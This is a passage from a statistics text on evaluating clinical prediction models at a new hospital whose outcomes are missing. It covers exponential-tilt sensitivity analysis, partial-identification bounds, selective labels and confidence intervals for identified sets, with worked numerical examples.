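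### Combining changes in records with changes in patient mix

Like the other methods that reweight source patients, KL and α* cannot represent a new analyser that reads slightly high for everyone. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows changes to both the covariates and the weight of each source record, while the recorded outcomes stay fixed. Its criterion is the smallest total change at which the weighted average loss reaches a chosen limit. The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ set how heavily changes to covariates and weights, respectively, count towards that total.

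If θ₁ is infinite, only the weights can change, and with a suitable cost function the criterion reduces to the KL measure. If θ₂ is infinite, only the covariates can change. For an error rate, a correctly classified patient's covariates then need to change only enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold, so a model with many patients just short of the threshold is fragile in this sense. Allowing only one feature to change shows how much the model depends on that feature being measured in the same way.

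Blanchet and colleagues applied the criterion to models of income, insurance cover and death from COVID-19. The COVID-19 data came from 6,882 patients in Brazil in early 2020. They compared a neural network trained in the ordinary way with one trained on deliberately altered records and one trained with extra weight on patients with high losses. In all three datasets, training on altered records gave the most stable model when changes to covariates were penalised lightly, and extra weight on high losses gave the most stable model when changes to the patient mix were penalised lightly. Because the ranking depends on these penalties, a hospital choosing between such models would have to decide whether it expects different measurements or different patients.

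## Sensitivity analysis when the target hospital's outcomes are missing

When a target hospital has sent its patients' covariates but not their outcomes, the main doubt is whether conditional transportability holds. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes that it fails by a certain amount, calculates the model's performance under that assumption, and repeats the calculation for other amounts.

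### Multiplying everyone's odds

In their 2023 paper on transporting prediction models, Steingrimsson and colleagues measure the failure with a single number, γ. Write g(x) for the outcome probability of source patients with covariates x. For a yes-or-no outcome, the *exponential tilt* model assumes that every patient's odds of the outcome are e^γ times as high at the target as at the source. The outcome probability at the target is therefore

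g_γ(x) = e^γ g(x) / (e^γ g(x) + 1 − g(x)).

If γ is 0, conditional transportability holds. If γ is ln 2 (about 0.69), everyone's odds of the outcome double, so a probability of 10% becomes 18% and one of 60% becomes 75%. For a numerical outcome such as length of stay, the model multiplies the source density of each value y by e^(γq(y)), where q is an increasing function that the evaluator chooses, and rescales the result to integrate to 1.

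The number γ is a *sensitivity parameter*, which measures how badly an assumption fails and can't be estimated from the available data. Steingrimsson and colleagues took the tilt from research on clinical trials with missing outcomes. The problem is similar because the outcomes of all the target's patients are missing.

The model can also describe how patients come to be at one hospital or the other. Suppose that 1,000 source patients share the same covariates and 100 of them have the outcome. If their odds double at the target, a target with 1,100 such patients has 200 with the outcome and 900 without it. In the combined records, patients with the outcome are split two to one in favour of the target, while those without it are split evenly. In general, Bayes' theorem gives

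log-odds of being a target patient = a(x) + γy,

where y is 1 for patients with the outcome and 0 for the rest, and a(x) is the log-odds for patients who have covariates x but not the outcome. A death ten years from now cannot influence where a patient goes for treatment, but unrecorded frailty can affect both. A clinician can therefore think of γ as the target's tendency to attract patients who will do badly for reasons missing from the records. Worse care at the target could produce the same tilt without any selection.

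### The target risk for a given γ

Once γ is fixed, the target risk follows from the source outcomes and the target covariates. Let h be the model's prediction for a patient, L(1, h) the loss if the outcome happens, and L(0, h) the loss if it does not. The patient's expected loss at the target is

b(x) = g_γ(x) L(1, h) + (1 − g_γ(x)) L(0, h),

and the target risk is the average of b(x) over the target's patients. Positivity is still necessary because g(x) comes from source patients with the same covariates.

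Sometimes the source patients are part of the target population, for example when a hospital has followed up only some of its own patients. The average loss then includes the losses of patients with recorded outcomes unchanged. If 40% of the patients have recorded outcomes, γ affects only the losses assumed for the other 60%.

A second invented example shows how the risk changes with γ. Half of the target's patients are at low risk (a predicted probability of 10%) and half are at high risk (60%). The predictions are exactly right at the source. The table gives the results if everyone's odds halve, stay the same or double at the target.

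| | Odds halved | Odds unchanged | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome probability, low-risk group | 5.3% | 10% | 18.2% |
| Outcome probability, high-risk group | 42.9% | 60% | 75% |
| Prevalence (share of all patients with the outcome) | 24.1% | 35% | 46.6% |
| Brier risk, low-risk group | 0.052 | 0.090 | 0.155 |
| Brier risk, high-risk group | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| **Brier risk, all patients** | **0.163** | **0.165** | **0.183** |

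The overall Brier risk hardly changes across the table, although the prevalence nearly doubles, because the tilt moves the outcome probability in the same direction in both groups. A patient's expected Brier loss is h² + g_γ(1 − 2h), which rises with the outcome probability g_γ when the prediction h is below 50% and falls when h is above 50%. More frequent outcomes therefore increase the loss for patients with predictions of 10% and reduce it for those with predictions of 60%, and the two changes partly cancel. They would add up if the odds rose in one group and fell in the other, so the range of possible Brier risks is wider when the odds in each group can change separately.

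The lowest Brier risk, 0.1626, occurs when the odds are about 0.65 times those at the source. An evaluator who calculated the risk only at the two ends of a range could therefore miss the lowest or highest risk within it, although the difference is tiny here.

The Brier risk can also stay stable while the model's calibration worsens. When the odds of the outcome halve, the overall Brier risk is slightly lower than at the source, but the model overestimates everyone's outcome probability. It predicts a 60% chance for high-risk patients, only 43% of whom will have the outcome. The Brier risk does not rise because outcomes in the low-risk group have become rarer and easier to predict, which offsets the poor calibration. An evaluator should therefore report the average prediction and the assumed prevalence alongside the Brier risk.

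### Estimating the risk from records

The *plug-in* estimator uses a second model, ĝ, trained on source records to estimate each patient's outcome probability. For every target patient, the evaluator applies the tilt to ĝ and calculates the expected loss, then averages these losses. This estimate can be accurate even if the prediction model under evaluation is badly calibrated, but errors in ĝ directly affect the estimate.

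The *augmented* estimator corrects the plug-in estimate with the recorded losses of source patients. For each source patient, the evaluator takes the difference between the actual loss and the estimate of b(x), and multiplies it by the weight

[(1 − p̂(x)) / p̂(x)] × e^(γy) / (e^γ ĝ(x) + 1 − ĝ(x)).

Here p̂(x) is the estimated probability that a patient with covariates x in the combined records belongs to the source. The first factor makes the mix of source patients match the target's, and the second applies the tilt to their outcomes. The correction is the sum of these weighted differences divided by the number of target patients.

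If γ is 0, the second factor equals 1 and the estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning it approaches the right answer in large samples if either ĝ or p̂ is right. For any other γ, ĝ also appears in the weights, so a good p̂ can't make up for a bad ĝ. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that the estimate still approaches the right answer when ĝ is right, even if p̂ is wrong. Miao, Zhao and Kang (2024) found the same limitation for treatment effects in *Transporting causal effects from a randomized trial without "transportability"*. They explain that the tilt acts on the outcome model, so knowing which patients are at the target adds no information about it.

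Suppose ĝ is 20% for the low-risk group instead of the true 10%, while p̂ is exactly right. At γ = 0, the correction removes the whole error. If the odds double, the plug-in estimate of the group's outcome probability at the target is 33%, compared with a true value of 18%. The augmented estimate is 19%, so the correction still removes most of the error.

The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the error in ĝ, so the evaluator can use flexible machine learning methods that improve slowly with sample size. Miao and colleagues' conditions for a valid confidence interval include that the error in ĝ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). They still recommend starting with the plug-in approach and a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled records to measure sampling error, because this is simpler and the more complex estimator is not doubly robust either.

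Steingrimsson and colleagues also show how to recover double robustness by modelling the selection term a(x) directly instead of building the weights from ĝ. The estimate then converges to the correct value if either a(x) or b(x) is modelled correctly. But their method for estimating a(x) requires a formula with a fixed number of coefficients, so the evaluator cannot combine it with flexible machine learning.

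### Finding γ from the target's prevalence

Few clinicians could say whether the odds of death are 1.5 or 3 times as high at another hospital for patients who already share twenty covariates. They can more easily say how many of the hospital's patients die, and the hospital may publish the figure even if it cannot share individual outcomes. Steingrimsson and colleagues use this figure to choose γ. If the target's prevalence is π, the evaluator solves

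the average of g_γ(x) over the target's patients = π.

The left side always rises with γ, so each prevalence between 0% and 100% has exactly one solution.

If the two-group hospital knows that 40% of its patients have the outcome, the solution is γ = 0.30. Each patient's odds of the outcome are then 1.35 times as high as at the source, and the Brier risk is 0.170. If clinicians know only that the prevalence is between 30% and 45%, the odds are between 0.74 and 1.82 times as high as at the source, and the Brier risk is between 0.163 and 0.179. Clinicians only have to estimate the prevalence, which the evaluator can convert into values of γ.

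The prevalence has to refer to the same kind of patients, outcome definition and length of follow-up as the model does. For example, a hospital's death rate for all heart patients would give the wrong γ for a model used only in candidates for surgery.

Even knowing the prevalence exactly does not establish that the tilt has the right form. A prevalence of 40% could also arise if the outcome probability doubled in the low-risk group and stayed the same in the high-risk group. The Brier risk would then be 0.205, which is higher than the 0.170 from the tilt and higher than every value in the table. So the prevalence is enough to determine γ, but it determines the Brier risk only if everyone's odds change by the same factor.

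Adjusting a model's predictions to a new prevalence is common and relies on a related assumption. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) points out that this adjustment treats sensitivity and specificity as the same in both populations, and argues that this requires strong assumptions about the causes of disease. Under this assumption, the target differs from the source by a pure outcome shift, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same number and is therefore a special case of the tilt. A pure outcome shift also determines how the covariate mix must change. If the two-group source had equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk patients, an outcome shift that doubled everyone's odds would make 59% of the target's patients high-risk. An analyst could check that percentage against the target's records. The tilt alone does not restrict the covariate mix, so it covers more situations,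 but the analyst cannot use the target's covariates to detect when it is wrong.

### Deaths after coronary surgery

Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrated the method with the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which began in 1975 and compared surgery plus medical therapy with medical therapy alone. Of 2,099 eligible patients with stable coronary disease, 780 agreed to be randomised. The other 1,319 declined and were followed as an observational group. The source was the 430 patients in the observational group who had surgery. The target was the patients randomised to surgery, who numbered 368 according to the paper's text and 337 according to its table of patient characteristics. The outcome was death within ten years.

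The two groups differed in some recorded ways. For example, 74% of the source patients had disease in the first part of a coronary artery, compared with 61% of the target patients. The source patients had also chosen surgery with their doctors, possibly for unrecorded reasons, which gave some cause to doubt conditional transportability.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression with 20 covariates on about half of the source patients and evaluated it on the rest. They treated the target's known outcomes as missing. The ten-year death rate among non-randomised patients was 18.6%, and the researchers considered target prevalences from 9.3% to 37.2%, half to twice that rate. These correspond to γ from −0.95 to 1.25, or odds of death 0.39 to 3.5 times those at the source. The augmented estimate of the Brier risk ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. More flexible models for ĝ and p̂ gave similar results.

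This range is much wider than in the two-group example, only partly because the tilts are larger. With the same values of γ, the two-group Brier risk would stay between 0.163 and 0.213. The death rate among the surgery patients was about 19%, so most of them probably had predictions well below 50%. Additional deaths would therefore increase the expected loss for nearly all of them, with little decrease among the others to offset it.

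For comparison, a model that gave every patient the same prediction of 18.6% would have had a Brier risk between 0.09 and 0.27 over the same prevalences. So most of the range's width comes from uncertainty about how many patients die, and the estimates provide little evidence that the 20 covariates improved the predictions. The augmented estimator also depends on ĝ being right, and if the death rate was similar in both halves of the source data, ĝ was fitted with 20 covariates to data with only about 40 deaths.

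The trial's own outcomes provide a check on part of the analysis. According to *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017), the study lost no patients to follow-up in the first ten years. *Extending Inferences from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (2024), a review of methods for applying trial results elsewhere, gives a ten-year death rate of 17.4% for the patients randomised to surgery (95% confidence interval 13.5% to 21.3%). The assumed range of prevalences therefore contained the target's death rate, which was close to the source's. Limiting prevalence to that confidence interval would have reduced the assumed range by more than two-thirds and probably made the range of Brier risks much narrower.

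A full check would compare the range of 0.11 to 0.27 with the Brier risk calculated from the target's recorded deaths. Steingrimsson and colleagues do not report this comparison in their main analysis, and the later journal version uses lung cancer screening data instead. The coronary analysis therefore illustrates the method but does not test whether the range contains the target's actual Brier risk. Such a test would have been easy to pass, because the two death rates were so similar.

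### The same γ can mean different things

The size of γ depends on which covariates the evaluator includes. Miao, Zhao and Kang (2025) call this an important caveat of the model in *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization*. Suppose that in the two-group example the source and target have the same mix of patients. Doubling the odds in each group raises the overall prevalence from 35% to 46.6%, which multiplies the overall odds by only 1.62. The same change is therefore γ = 0.69 for an evaluator who recorded the groups and γ = 0.48 for one who did not. This property of odds ratios is called *non-collapsibility*.

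A value of γ from one study is therefore not reliable for another study with different covariates. This dependence on the covariates also complicates a popular way of choosing γ, which is to omit a recorded covariate and measure the size of the resulting violation. Miao and colleagues (2024) add that this benchmark can be misleading when the omitted covariate is correlated with others.

They propose keeping the same covariates and splitting the source data into two dissimilar parts instead. One part stands in for the target, and because its outcomes are available, the evaluator can find which tilts would have given the right answer. For a prediction model, the parts might be teaching hospitals and community hospitals. The resulting values of γ measure the unrecorded differences between those hospitals, not between the source and the real target.

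Miao and colleagues tried this on an experiment with political advertising. They used data from five other states to estimate the ads' effect on voter turnout in Georgia's 159 counties. The results depended heavily on how they split the data. When they split it into northern and southern states, the resulting tilts were wide enough that the effect could be significantly positive or significantly negative in 136 counties. When they split voters by support for Donald Trump, the effect stayed insignificant in 153 counties.

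Their procedure keeps only tilts that work in both directions, from the first part to the second and back. This rule would not suit a prediction model with a single γ. If γ is 0.5 from teaching hospitals to community hospitals, it is −0.5 in reverse, so a large and precisely measured difference would leave no value that works both ways. Miao and colleagues regard the difference between Trump's supporters and other voters as the larger one, yet it produced the smaller set of tilts. An evaluator of a prediction model could instead use 0.5 and −0.5 as the ends of the range.

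Miao and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a range by reporting only the slope of the estimate at γ = 0. For the Brier risk, the slope is the average of g(1 − g)(1 − 2h) over the target's patients. In the two-group example it is 0.012, so a linear extrapolation puts the increase in Brier risk from doubling the odds at about 0.008. The actual increase is 0.018. Miao and colleagues intend the slope for small violations. For a prediction model, it can be misleadingly low when the changes in different groups cancel near γ = 0.

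Analysts can also choose a probability distribution for the sensitivity parameter. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) does this for treatment effects, with a parameter that measures how much the effect in a trial differs from the effect in the target population. Doing the same for γ would give one interval that reflects both sampling error and doubt about transportability. But collecting more covariates from the target would never correct a badly chosen distribution.

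### Several source studies and tilts that vary

With several source studies, the evaluator can test part of the sensitivity model by checking whether the studies give similar estimates for the target. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, give each study its own γ and solve for it using the target's known prevalence. Each study then provides a separate estimate of the same quantity in the target, such as the share of patients with the outcome whom the prediction model flags.

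If the tilt model is right for every study, the odds of the outcome in any two studies must also differ by a factor that is the same for all patients. Suppose low-risk and high-risk patients have outcome probabilities of 10% and 60% in one study, and 18% and 75% in another. The odds are about twice as high in the second study for both groups, so a different γ for each study can bring them into agreement. If the second study's probabilities were instead 18% and 60%, no pair of γ values could do so.

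Disagreement of this kind shows that the model is wrong for at least one study, but not which one. The estimates can also agree when the model is wrong, for example if several teaching hospitals all differ from a rural target in the same way, with lower odds for younger patients and higher odds for older ones. If the evaluator accepts the model, any weighted average of the estimates is valid in large samples. The usual meta-analysis weights do not give the most precise average, because the estimates all rely on the same target records and so are not independent. The 2024 paper's data example, on lung cancer screening, assumes conditional transportability and does not use the tilts, so it provides no evidence about how well they work.

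The tilt can also vary with covariates, as Miao and colleagues (2025) note. For example, if the target hospital is known for its care of the elderly, an evaluator might use one γ for patients under 65 and another for older patients. This is more realistic, but the hospital's overall prevalence gives only one equation for two unknowns. Separate prevalences for the two age bands would determine both. In the two-group example, knowing the prevalence in the low-risk and high-risk groups would determine the Brier risk without any assumption about how the groups' odds change together.

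## Ranges that follow from missing outcomes without a model of the shift

An evaluator who doubts that every patient's odds change by the same factor can drop the tilt, start with no assumption about the missing outcomes, and find every value of the risk that the available records allow. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach to missing data since the late 1980s.

### Filling in the missing outcomes both ways

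A missing yes-or-no outcome has only two possible values, so we can find the lowest possible risk by giving every patient the value with the smaller loss, and the highest by using the value with the larger loss.

In the two-group example, half the patients are low-risk, with a predicted probability of 10%, and half are high-risk, with a predicted probability of 60%. A low-risk patient's Brier loss is 0.01 without the outcome and 0.81 with it. A high-risk patient's loss is 0.36 without the outcome and 0.16 with it. The lowest possible Brier risk is therefore (0.01 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.085, and the highest is (0.81 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.585.

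This calculation uses only the model's predictions for the target's patients, not the source hospital's outcomes, so it needs neither conditional transportability nor positivity. A narrow range doesn't show that the model is good, since a model that predicted 50% for every patient would have a Brier risk of exactly 0.25 whatever their outcomes were.

Known outcomes in the target narrow the range in proportion to the share of patients they cover. Suppose outcomes are known for 60% of each group and have the same frequencies as at the source. Those patients have a Brier risk of 0.165, and only the other 40% are uncertain, so the range is 0.133 to 0.333 and its width falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive the same proportionality for average ratings on a fixed scale.

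They call such a range *sharp* if every other valid range based on the same data and assumptions contains it. The Brier range of 0.085 to 0.585 is sharp because each value in it belongs to some possible target whose records look exactly like those the evaluator has. The lower end occurs if all the high-risk patients and none of the low-risk ones have the outcome, and the upper end occurs if the reverse is true. If a random share of patients follow the first pattern and the rest follow the second, varying that share produces every Brier score in between. No analysis of these records can exclude any value in the range without a further assumption. The range 0 to 1 is also valid, but not sharp.

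### How each assumption narrows the range

The table adds assumptions one at a time, keeping all the earlier ones.

| Added assumption | Range of the Brier risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 to 0.585 |
| High-risk patients have the outcome at least as often as low-risk ones | 0.085 to 0.485 |
| 40% of all patients have the outcome | 0.105 to 0.305 |
| Each group's odds are between half and twice those at the source | 0.131 to 0.196 |
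| Both groups' odds change by the same factor | 0.170 |

A clinician might readily accept the first added assumption, and the hospital's own statistics might support the next. The source outcomes matter only from the fourth row on, because that row's assumption is the first to connect the two hospitals. The exponential tilt in the last row reduces the range to a single value, but its assumption is much harder to defend than the others.

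When the prevalence is unknown and everyone's odds change by a common factor between one half and 2, as under the tilt, the Brier risk is between 0.163 and 0.183. Under the fourth assumption, each group's odds can change separately within the same limits, and the risk is between 0.131 and 0.215, a range four times as wide. The lowest value occurs when the odds halve in the low-risk group and double in the high-risk group, and the highest when they do the opposite. No value of γ in the tilt produces either case, so the ends of the tilt's range are bounds only if the evaluator believes in a common factor. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, make the same criticism of one-parameter models, which may miss values that fit everything the evaluator knows.

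The highest value is also plausible. It occurs when patients with predicted risks of 10% and 60% have outcome probabilities of 18% and 43%, so the predictions are too extreme in both directions. This could happen at any hospital where the recorded covariates are less informative than at the source.

### From limits on odds to limits on loss

Write Γ for the largest factor by which the odds may differ. If g(x) is the outcome probability of source patients with covariates x, the probability at the target is between

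g / (g + Γ(1 − g)) and Γg / (Γg + 1 − g).

To find the highest possible risk, the evaluator uses the upper limit on the outcome probability for every patient whose loss would be larger if the outcome occurred, and the lower limit for everyone else. With the Brier score, the upper limit applies to patients with predictions below 50%. Averaging the resulting expected losses over the target's patients gives a sharp bound, because one patient's limits do not restrict another's. The range is a single value when Γ = 1 and approaches the range with no assumptions as Γ grows.

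This is the tilt with γ replaced by a function of the covariates whose values can lie anywhere between −ln Γ and ln Γ. It also corresponds to *Rosenbaum's sensitivity model*, which researchers use to study how unrecorded differences between patients could affect conclusions about treatments. In that model, two patients with the same covariates can differ by at most a factor of Γ in their odds of being in one group rather than the other. Here the groups are the target and the source.

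The *marginal sensitivity model* compares a patient's odds with the average odds for everyone who has the same covariates. By Bayes' theorem, the probabilities of having and not having the outcome can then each change by at most a factor of Γ. With Γ = 2, a source probability of 10% could become 5% to 20%, and one of 60% could become 30% to 80%. The Brier risk is then between 0.125 and 0.235, a wider range than Rosenbaum's model gives with the same limit. An evaluator who reports "Γ = 2" therefore has to say which model they used.

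Rambachan and colleagues convert both models into limits on the ratio of outcome probabilities, but leave out the corresponding limits on the probability of not having the outcome. The resulting bounds are valid but sometimes wider than necessary. For example, in the marginal model with a limit of 2, they would let a probability of 60% rise to 100% instead of 80%. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to set limits on outcomes directly, because few people can assess how unrecorded information influenced the past decisions of doctors or judges.

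### When clinicians decide whose outcome is known

Outcomes can also be missing within one hospital. In a *selective labels* problem, the data include outcomes only for people whom somebody chose to test, treat or otherwise select. For example, a hospital may know who had a blocked artery only among the patients it sent for angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses such a dataset. All 2,688 patients had a heart scan for coronary artery disease, but only 471 had angiography to check the result.

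| Scan result | Disease found | No disease found | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 |

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Sensitivity is lowest if no unchecked patient with a positive scan has the disease and every unchecked patient with a negative scan does. It is then 195 / 1,421, or 14%. It is highest under the opposite assumption, at 1,191 / 1,196, or 99.6%.

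The next table shows the effect of several alternative assumptions, each comparing unchecked patients with checked patients who had the same scan result.

| Assumption about unchecked patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% to 99.6% | 3% to 84% |
| Disease is no more common than in checked patients | 58% to 99% | 48% to 62% |
| Odds of disease are between half and twice those of checked patients | 66% to 91% | 52% to 66% |
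| Disease is equally common in both | 82% | 59% |

The assumption in the second row is plausible if clinicians sent the patients who seemed sickest for angiography. It raises the lowest possible sensitivity from 14% to 58% without requiring anyone to choose a number.

Sensitivity and specificity do not vary independently. A sensitivity of 99.6% requires a particular set of outcomes, and with those outcomes the specificity is 84%, so it cannot also be 3%. Arifin and Yusof mention a method that plots all the possible pairs as a "test ignorance region", which is smaller than the rectangle formed by the two separate ranges.

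For comparison, Arifin and Yusof report three point estimates of the sensitivity. Using only the checked patients gives 97.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 95% to 99.7%. Assuming that disease is equally common in checked and unchecked patients with the same scan result gives 82%. A statistical model that lets the decision to check depend on the disease itself gives 71%, with an interval of 62% to 80% that does not overlap the first.

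The model's other estimates imply that clinicians checked the healthier patients, the opposite of what most people would expect. By those estimates, about 74% of unchecked patients with positive scans had the disease, compared with 46% of checked ones. Among patients with negative scans, about 30% of the unchecked and 11% of the checked had it. Readers can't see this from the single estimate of 71%, but someone who had to choose a row in the table would probably have noticed it.

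### Narrowing the range with other records

An *instrumental variable* can narrow the range without our assuming a limit on how much tested and untested patients differ. Such a variable affects whether a patient gets the test but, among patients with the same covariates, is unrelated to the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues mention the day or shift on which a patient arrives, and the random assignment of cases to decision-makers.

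Suppose a hospital assigns similar patients at random to two doctors, who each test 60% of them. One doctor finds disease in 25% of all her patients and rules it out in 35%, so between 25% and 65% of them have it. The other finds it in 15% and rules it out in 45%, so the range is 15% to 55%. Random assignment means that disease is equally common in both groups, so both ranges must hold, and the true figure is between 25% and 55%. Pooling the doctors' records would have given a wider range, 20% to 60%. If the two doctors' ranges had not overlapped, disease could not have been equally common in both groups.

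With many doctors, the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit are often extreme by chance, so the estimated range tends to be too narrow. The maximum and minimum are also not smooth functions, which complicates the statistics. Rambachan and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations, which lie slightly inside the exact limits and so narrow the range a little more. They explain how to extend their estimators to these approximations but do not try them on real data.

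A *proxy outcome* that is available for everyone can also help. Suppose half of the tested patients had a heart attack, and later records show heart treatment for 85% of those who did and 5% of those who didn't. The records then agree with the test for 90% of tested patients. Among untested patients, 20% have a record of heart treatment. If the records are also right for 90% of untested patients, Rambachan and colleagues' formula implies that between 10% and 30% of untested patients had a heart attack.

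Chen and colleagues instead assume that the proxy is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing, given the true outcome and covariates. The rates of 85% and 5% then also apply to untested patients, and only a heart attack rate of about 19% can produce the observed 20%. If the outcome has more categories than the proxy can separate, the result is a range rather than a single value. In an experiment with customer-service conversations, using a language model's assessments of the conversation as proxies narrowed the ranges by about 89%.

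Both assumptions are doubtful in the heart attack example. Doctors are less likely to treat an undiagnosed heart attack, so treatment records would miss more of the heart attacks among untested patients, and the true rate could be well above 19%.

### Bounds on the errors of a credit score

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to loans, which have the same problem because a bank sees defaults only on loans it has made. Their data covered 372,346 applications to an Australian bank. About a third were funded, and 2.0% of those defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed that rejected or withdrawn applications would have defaulted between 1 and Γ times as often as funded ones with the same covariates.

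For the mean squared error, or Brier risk, the calculation works patient by patient, or here loan by loan, as described above. Sensitivity at a given threshold is harder to bound, because the missing outcomes affect both the number of defaults detected and the total number of defaults. Rambachan and colleagues show that solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives its limits.

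If the missing outcomes followed the same pattern as the recorded ones, the mean squared error would be 0.143 and the AUROC would be 0.637. The mean squared error was between 0.138 and 0.182 with Γ = 2, and the AUROC was between 0.575 and 0.705 with Γ = 1.5. These ranges are narrow enough to be informative, but the squared error is puzzlingly high. Predicting a 2% chance of default for everyone would give a squared error of only about 0.02 on the funded loans, so the model's scores were probably not calibrated probabilities for this population.

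The researchers also looked for the smallest Γ that would overturn a conclusion. The score's error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the others, and the two groups' ranges begin to overlap only at Γ = 1.69. So anyone who thinks the score might be equally accurate for both groups would have to argue that unfunded applications could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. A loan officer might be able to judge whether that is plausible, which is a more specific question than whether the missing data matter.

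### The assumptions behind a single estimate

A new hospital often presents both problems, because the source has outcomes only for tested patients and the target has none. Ulichney and Coston obtain a single estimate of the target risk by weighting each tested source patient. The weight is the ratio of how common such patients are at the target to how common they are at the source, divided by their probability of being tested. A tested patient counts eight times if such patients are twice as common at the target and clinicians test a quarter of them. A correction similar to those in earlier sections then reduces the effect of errors in the weights.

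The estimate relies on four assumptions:

- Among source patients with the same covariates, testing is unrelated to the outcome.
- Conditional transportability holds.
- Every kind of source patient has some chance of being tested.
- No kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times as common at the target as at the source.

Ulichney and Coston point out that the first two assumptions cannot be tested directly from the data. They trained models at one eICU hospital and estimated their errors at three others. When they simulated the outcomes and the testing decisions, so the true errors were known, their estimator had the least bias at all three. They then used real laboratory results, such as a blood marker of heart failure. For that marker, the unadjusted error at the source hospital was clearly lower than their estimates for two of the other hospitals. This part of the study could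 not show which figure was right, because the results of tests that clinicians did not order are unknown. In separate simulations that violated either of the first two assumptions, every estimator became more biased as the violation grew.

An evaluator could replace both of those assumptions with limits. Suppose 10% of the tested patients in a group have the outcome, and clinicians test half the group. If the odds of the outcome for untested patients are between half and twice those for tested patients, the outcome probability for the whole group is between 7.6% and 14.1%. If the group's odds in the target population can also differ from those in the source by a factor of up to 2, its outcome probability in the target is between 4% and 25%, with the upper limit about six times the lower.

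### Confidence intervals for a range

These limits are estimates when computed from a sample. The *identified set* is the range that would remain with unlimited data. A confidence interval can be designed to cover either the whole set or only the true value, which is one point in it.

Suppose an evaluator estimates the range 0.131 to 0.215, with a standard error of 0.01 at each end. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives 0.111 to 0.235, which covers the whole identified set, and therefore the true value, at least 95% of the time. If the interval only needs to cover the true value, it can be shorter, because the true value cannot be near both ends of a wide range and so only one end is likely to cause a miss. Extending each end by 1.64 standard errors gives 0.115 to 0.231, which covers the true value at least 95% of the time but might cover the whole set only 90% of the time.

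The shorter interval misses the true value too often when the range is narrow compared with its sampling error. If Γ is almost 1, the two ends of the range nearly coincide and the interval can miss on either side, so the multiplier has to return to 1.96. Imbens and Manski proposed an interval in 2004 that adjusts the multiplier to the width of the range, and Stoye refined the theory in 2009. Evaluators should say which kind of interval they report, because readers may otherwise assume the shorter one is meant to cover the whole range.

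Ordinary confidence intervals work well when each limit is a smooth average. In simulations by Rambachan and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals for individual limits had 93% to 95% coverage. Chen and colleagues warn that the standard bootstrap can fail when a small change in the data can switch which constraint determines the limit, so they use subsamples instead.

None of these intervals accounts for error in the choice of Γ, and a larger sample would not narrow the identified set. Values in the middle of the range are no more likely than values at the ends, unless the evaluator has another reason to think so.

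### Whether such ranges are too wide to use

A common objection is that nobody can act on a range like 0.085 to 0.585, and for this range the objection is fair. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a Brier risk of 0.25, which lies inside the range, so we cannot tell from the range whether the model is better than a constant guess.

Wide ranges are usually defended on the grounds that their width shows how much the assumptions were contributing. The heart-scan estimates support this, since three precise answers disagreed because of assumptions that could not be checked against the data. But the width helps a hospital choose only when the evaluator finds out which assumption would settle the decision. In the two-group example, the highest possible Brier risk stays below 0.25 until Γ reaches about 2.95, so the hospital can ask its clinicians whether the odds for similar patients could differ threefold.

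Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision. In *Bounding the Predictive Values of COVID-19 Antibody Tests*, Manski (2020) assumes that a test's sensitivity and specificity are known and that only the prevalence is uncertain. For example, if a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and between 2% and 20% of the population has been infected, someone who tests positive has a 27% to 82% chance of having been infected. That range is too wide for most purposes. Someone who tests negative has a 97% to 99.8% chance of not having been infected, which most people could act on.

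Two models can be compared more precisely than their separate ranges would allow, because the same outcomes are missing for both. Suppose a second model is identical to the first except that it predicts 20% instead of 10% for low-risk patients. With Γ = 2, each model's Brier risk has a wide range, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. Yet the second model's risk can be at most 0.010 higher or 0.003 lower than the first's, so the choice between them makes little difference.

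The range can also show which missing outcomes would be most useful to collect. Suppose researchers performed angiography on a large random sample of the unchecked patients with negative heart scans and found disease in 11%, the same rate as among the checked patients with negative scans. The sensitivity would then be between 58% and 89%, even with no assumption about the unchecked patients with positive scans. If the researchers instead sampled the unchecked patients with positive scans and found disease in 46%, the sensitivity would be between 35% and 99%. But angiography is invasive, and it is hardest to justify for patients with negative scans.

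## Bounds from causal diagrams and several source hospitals

An evaluator with outcome records from several hospitals may know that each resembles the target in a different way. For example, one might treat patients as the target does, while another has the same mix of patients. Sometimes the evaluator can combine these similarities into a single estimate of the target risk. When that is impossible, they may still be able to calculate an upper bound on the risk. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a causal diagram to calculate this bound without any records from the target, not even covariates.

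### Marking what may differ between hospitals

In a *structural causal model*, each variable has a rule that determines its value from its direct causes and some unrecorded influences. The rule and the distribution of those influences make up the variable's *mechanism*. In a causal diagram, a two-headed arrow joins variables that share an unrecorded cause.

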